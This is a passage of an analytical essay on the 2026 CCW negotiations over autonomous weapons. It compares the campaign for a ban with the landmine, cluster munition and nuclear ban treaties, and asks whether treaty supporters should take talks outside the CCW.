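Russia and the United States gave their reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. The Russian delegate said the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Russia wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion.

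Supporters of new rules answer that the laws of war bind states and individuals, not machines, so it may be unclear who is responsible when a system picks the wrong target. In den Bosch summarised that argument, without endorsing it, in a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint.

The United States wanted to spend the next mandate clarifying how existing law applies and which measures would help states comply with it, though its delegate did not explicitly reject a treaty. It asked for several years of talks, more sessions per year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The delegate said these exchanges would inform "the elaboration of an instrument", a phrase close to the one the parties agreed on in November.

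China's position was less clear. Its delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. India considered the agreed elements a strong foundation and wanted enough time for further deliberation, with no interference in legitimate research. Israel stressed that the report left open what kind of instrument might follow, and said it was ready for more discussion.

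India's delegate added that governments should avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies". India was objecting in advance to the stigma that Price describes for landmines and that campaigners hope to attach to autonomous weapons.

All five governments wanted the work to stay in the CCW, and Russia, India and South Africa warned against parallel talks elsewhere. A government that opposes a treaty has an obvious reason to prefer a forum where it holds a veto, but that cannot be the only reason, because South Africa was calling for negotiations. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and operate these weapons.

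### The Seventh Review Conference

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico had belonged to the core group of the Ottawa Process. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that all seven states wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the CCW's annual meeting that year. The proposal named no particular prohibitions and took the September elements as its starting point.

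Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, released a version with a slower timetable on 23 October. He proposed 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Stop Killer Robots still wanted the negotiations completed in one year, and said states should reject a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol.

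Either version would have committed the parties to negotiate, with the aim of a protocol binding on the states that accept it, and to finish by a set date, but the conference kept only the date.

The meeting opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. The day before, Løvold wrote in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observer organisations, particularly the European Union, speak. Russia then blocked the agenda. On Tuesday Pakistan told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided about autonomous weapons.

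*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the closed-door talks that followed. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so its judgements are partisan. But it describes the sequence of drafts in specific detail, and that sequence fits the news agencies' reports of the outcome.

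A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", which would have repeated the verbs in the expert group's expiring mandate. "Instrument or instruments" had appeared as an alternative to "protocol". A new sentence suggested that the document would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

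On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand, since the CCW is already a framework. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty still kept making concessions. They changed the "framework protocol" to a "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped that presumption.

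Switzerland and Norway had both said in September that they could accept a mix of binding and non-binding parts as long as the aim was a binding instrument, so the mix alone was not a defeat for the treaty's supporters. But without the presumption of a protocol, nothing in the text committed the parties to aiming for a binding instrument.

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

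### Two readings of the result

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The wording gives some support to the hopeful reading, because the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, while the new one covers an instrument itself and sets a date. After 13 years, the parties had agreed for the first time to draft one. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The New Indian Express, described the outcome as a path towards an international agreement.

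Campaigners saw the mandate as a retreat. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said the parties had put the problem off for two more years. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. As early as March, in den Bosch expected the parties to miss that deadline. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States obtained a process in which either can veto any move towards binding rules.

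Governments opposed to prohibitions would also have had a veto under Schialer's proposal, because any party could have blocked the finished protocol. But if the parties had set out to negotiate a protocol with prohibitions, a government that opposed it would eventually have had to reject a treaty in public. Under the mandate the parties adopted, such a government can take part until 2028, remove what it dislikes and still support the result.

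The parties could finish on time in 2028 by agreeing on a non-binding instrument that restates existing law. The expert group's record makes this fairly likely. The group also had a deadline and a duty to reach consensus, and it met both by deleting provisions that most of its members wanted to keep.

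## Whether the landmine strategy would work for autonomous weapons

Some of the campaigners who must now decide whether to wait until 2028 have left the CCW before. Human Rights Watch helped launch the ICBL in 1992 and calls itself a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots in a statement to the CCW's annual meeting (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Mines Action Canada and Jody Williams also helped found the newer campaign. Its first coordinator was Mary Wareham, who wrote the chapter on American policy in *To Walk Without Fear*. Wareham and Steve Goose, Williams's co-author in the book, later edited Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a study of how to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

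Campaigners against autonomous weapons also organised themselves much as the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) had. When Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva predicted that it would lead a coalition with many of its old partners from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. By May 2020 Stop Killer Robots had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Like the ICBL, it briefs diplomats, works with sympathetic governments and wants a binding treaty.

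### Rosert and Sauer's objection

In 2020 two German political scientists, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the Stop Killer Robots campaign had copied earlier campaigns too closely. They were sympathetic critics, since Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that co-founded the campaign. They compared it with the campaigns against anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, the second of which the CCW banned in 1995, by looking at how campaigners described each weapon, whom they mobilised and where they negotiated.

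Rosert and Sauer thought the coalition-building and expert briefings worked well again, but the message did not. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but sounds like science fiction, which helped opponents call the talks premature. Campaigners also argued that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. That will always be true of mines, but the argument would fail for autonomous weapons if software became able to make the distinction, which it might.

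They therefore proposed basing the case on human dignity and asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control, instead of the ban the campaign had sought. They also advised campaigners to stay in the CCW and lobby for majority voting, since its consensus rule is a custom that the convention does not strictly require.

The campaign was already moving towards a duty of human control in 2019, and Human Rights Watch's study now calls for bans on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and for duties covering all the others. The advice on voting has held up less well. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that the November conference never formally adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure. Since the parties could not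 get the existing rules adopted, they had little chance of replacing the most important one, the rule on voting.

Human Rights Watch reached the opposite conclusion about the forum in 2022, but Rosert and Sauer had good reason to advise patience, given the evidence available in 2020. They counted only 30 CCW parties in favour of a ban and found no government ready to lead.

### Comparing the conditions

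| Condition | Landmines, 1996–97 | Autonomous weapons, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A lead government willing to set a date | Canada | None outside the CCW |
| A forum without a veto | The Oslo conference | Possible, but nobody has convened one |
| A weapon that is easy to define | Yes, once "primarily" was gone | An agreed description, but no agreed line between banned and permitted weapons |
| Visible victims | Thousands of survivors | Few cases that anyone can trace to autonomy |
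| Low military value | For most signatories | No |

**Leadership.** A lack of supporting states is no longer the main obstacle. Rosert and Sauer cited research suggesting that a norm starts to spread quickly once about a third of all states support it, including influential ones. The 76 states ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft exceed that share. Only 25 states backed a declaration on cluster munitions in 2006, when Norway took that issue out of the CCW.

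But many of these governments have offered to negotiate only where other states can block the talks. The joint statement of 42 countries that Automated Decision Research quotes was about "negotiations within the CCW". In September 2026, ministers at a New York forum again asked for talks to begin at the Review Conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The seven states that proposed a one-year timetable look like a core group, but they gave way when Russia refused to negotiate. According to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

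Canada announced its conference as the 1996 review closed, and Norway announced a separate process on the last day of the 2006 review. As of 24 November 2026, the press had reported no similar announcement on autonomous weapons, either in Geneva on 21 November or since. One could still come, since Axworthy did not set a deadline until five months after the failed 1996 review.

The CCW fails the forum condition, but willing states could fairly easily meet it elsewhere. Any government can invite others to a conference and propose a two-thirds voting rule. This would be politically difficult, because the host would be defying both the United States and Russia.

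The description of autonomous weapons that the parties agreed on in September 2026 removes part of the definition problem Rosert and Sauer identified. They pointed out that autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. An operator may switch it on for one task and off for another, and an autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Autonomy in weapons also predates the current debate. Some defensive systems have engaged targets without human intervention for decades, and Rosert and Sauer already consider the Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target, fully autonomous.

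A treaty could define autonomous weapons, but negotiators would still have to decide which of them to ban, a question that did not arise for mines.

**Victims.** According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. Stanciuc reports campaigners' claims that armies have tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, says that "slaughterbots" are already killing civilians.

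There is little public evidence of harm from autonomous weapons. Deen's article on the failed talks describes drone attacks that reportedly killed at least 19 people in Sudan over one weekend, ten of them children, but does not indicate that the drones chose their own targets. Doctors could recognise and count mine injuries, but a drone strike leaves the same wounds whether a person or a program picked the target, and often only the army that launched the drone knows which.

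A campaign can succeed without many victims. The CCW banned blinding lasers before armies had deployed them widely. The ICRC held four expert meetings on them between 1989 and 1991, and people could imagine going blind without seeing photographs. The United States first opposed the ban, then led the effort for it, but it got a narrow text that covered only weapons designed to blind permanently. Armies kept the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding munitions, so they gave up very little.

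Armies would lose much more military value by giving up autonomous weapons than by giving up landmines. Autonomous weapons need fewer operators and can react faster than a person. They can also work without a radio link, which matters when an enemy jams signals. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine, and Deen cites a New York Times report that drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front.

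Those claims are about drones in general, many of which people still fly, so they don't show how much autonomy adds. But an army that depends on drones has an obvious reason to want ones that keep working when the link to the operator fails. It would be hard to argue that such drones have limited military value, as the ICRC's 1996 booklet did for mines.

Some governments also claim a humanitarian benefit for autonomous weapons, which almost nobody did for mines. At the expert group's July 2022 meeting, Russia argued that autonomous weapons cannot "panic" as people do, and Cuba replied that panic might be a good thing. Human Rights Watch, which recounts the exchange, reports that India and the United States joined Russia in arguing that these weapons could reduce civilian casualties.

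Some supporters of the landmine treaty have not fully backed binding rules on autonomous weapons, probably because of the weapons' military value. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Britain, France, Germany and Japan signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, but a separate process on autonomous weapons would now start with several of them doubtful or opposed.

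### Two ways out of the CCW

States could negotiate a ban in a stand-alone process, as they did for landmines, or ask the UN General Assembly to convene negotiations. Each method has produced a treaty since 1997.

Norway launched the Oslo Process outside the CCW after states at the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon months earlier. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a ban. After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

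The organisers reused the entry declaration and the two-thirds rule from the Ottawa Process, and again needed no vote. Norway and its partners also kept control of the draft. They incorporated suggestions after each conference but did not print competing wordings in brackets, the practice that left the autonomous weapons mandate unfulfilled in November 2026.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is good evidence that the method did not depend on Axworthy or on landmines. It also attracted states that would have to give something up. Human Rights Watch reports that more than half of the countries with stockpiles took part, as did two-thirds of producers and users. By 2022 the convention had 110 parties. They had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, and reportedly none had used the weapon since adopting the convention. Less encouragingly, the United States began sending cluster munitions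 to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025.

But cluster munitions had the same features that helped the campaign against landmines. Unexploded bomblets injured civilians long after a war, survivors spoke at the negotiations, and governments could count what they had destroyed. The Oslo Process does not show that the landmine strategy works for a weapon without those features.

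The nuclear ban treaty is a test of the method on weapons that governments consider vital. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly voted in 2016 to convene negotiations, with 123 states in favour, and delegations adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, a vote that would have blocked it under a consensus rule.

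The process was quick because the opponents stayed away. No nuclear-armed state took part, and none has joined the treaty. Human Rights Watch regards their absence as an advantage because it removed resistance to ambitious provisions, and says the treaty strengthened the norm against nuclear weapons. That may be so, but the 68 states that were parties in October 2022 had no nuclear weapons to give up. The treaty shows that a majority of states can write a ban over the great powers' objections, but not that the ban will change what those powers deploy.

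For autonomous weapons, the Assembly route has some practical advantages. Every UN member could attend, including those outside the CCW, and no single state could block a mandate. The Assembly's consultations in New York in May 2025 covered human rights, ethics and security, which had received less attention in Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

In October 2026, 163 governments voted for a resolution addressed to the CCW, more than the 123 that voted to launch the nuclear negotiations. Some of the 163 would probably abstain on a resolution that bypassed the CCW. The General Assembly may also be less open to campaigners than a stand-alone process, because the nuclear negotiators excluded non-governmental organisations and the ICRC from the meetings that settled the final text.

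### Whether to leave now

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published on the day the conference ended, Tegmark urges governments to take the issue at once "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold likewise concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to seek rules elsewhere. In a comment under Løvold's article, Paul Hannon, a former head of Mines Action Canada, wrote that the CCW had achieved "nothing of substance since 1995". That undervalues the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, but the CCW has not banned a weapon since blinding lasers.

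The record supports campaigners' impatience with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that campaigners against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference, while the campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed through two, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It has now stayed through a third. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2022 that the CCW would at best produce a weak voluntary commitment, and nothing since has proved that prediction wrong.

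Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to negotiate outside the CCW. In his view, a new Oslo Process depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority is willing to act if it produces nothing useful. Waiting would let hesitant governments say that they had tried everything. It would also give armies two more years to buy these weapons and build their plans around them, so armies would have more to give up under a ban. The United States had asked for five years of talks on optional guidelines, so another extension in 2028 is easy to imagine.

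The main argument for staying in the CCW is that rules need to include the countries that make the weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer defends the CCW route, calling multilateral regulation "difficult, yet imperative and feasible". Human Rights Watch found that some supporters of a treaty privately worried about seeming to act in bad faith if they undermined talks they had asked for. It also found that others might doubt the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN.

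Human Rights Watch convincingly answers the objection that a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would lack legitimacy. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and in 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 parties, while the CCW had 126. The worry about bad faith also seems manageable, because states can negotiate elsewhere and keep attending the CCW meetings in Geneva. The absence of the military powers is harder to answer, and Human Rights Watch mostly replies that a strong treaty would influence them even if they didn't join.

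### A treaty without the military powers

Suppose that 80 or 100 states agreed on a treaty and the United States, Russia, China and Israel refused to sign. Members would have to keep the weapons they built or bought under human control. If the text followed the Mine Ban Treaty in forbidding assistance with banned activities, they would also have to limit their help to allies outside the new treaty. These obligations could matter a good deal if Germany, Britain or South Korea joined, since they make weapons and operate alongside American forces, but much less if the members were mainly countries with no plans to build autonomous weapons.

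Compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than compliance with the landmine ban. The Mine Ban Treaty has no routine inspections, but its members could count and destroy their stockpiled mines, more than 55 million by 2022, and outsiders could find newly laid ones. Software can't be accounted for in the same way, because a government can delete one copy and keep another. An inspector could confirm that a drone needs human approval to attack, but not whether the next update will remove that requirement. To show that a particular attack broke the rules, investigators would probably need the army's own records of who authorised it.

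Price thought workshops were unlikely to match the mine factories. This reassurance does not apply well to software, because one team can write a targeting program that thousands of others copy almost for free. Drones, sensors and explosives still have to be manufactured, which leaves governments some control over supply, but these parts have many lawful uses and a treaty could hardly ban them.

The remaining mechanism is stigma. Human Rights Watch told the CCW in 2022 that a treaty would slow an arms race by "stigmatizing the removal of human control". Rosert and Sauer were doubtful because stigma needs a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. A rule against machines that hunt people would be clearer than a rule about degrees of control, and the public could understand it without technical knowledge. But stigma restrained the United States on mines when it had little need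 of them, and did not restrain five European governments once they thought they needed mines. States that expect autonomous weapons to decide battles are unlikely to give them up because others disapprove, at least while their rivals keep them.

Even so, a treaty that includes all four powers is not available. The likely alternative is a voluntary text that they accept in 2028. If it contained detailed rules on testing and human control, it might change American practice more than a treaty that the United States ignored. But the parties cut much of that detail from the September 2026 report, which gives little reason to expect such rules. The case for staying in the CCW is therefore weaker than the presence of the military powers suggests.
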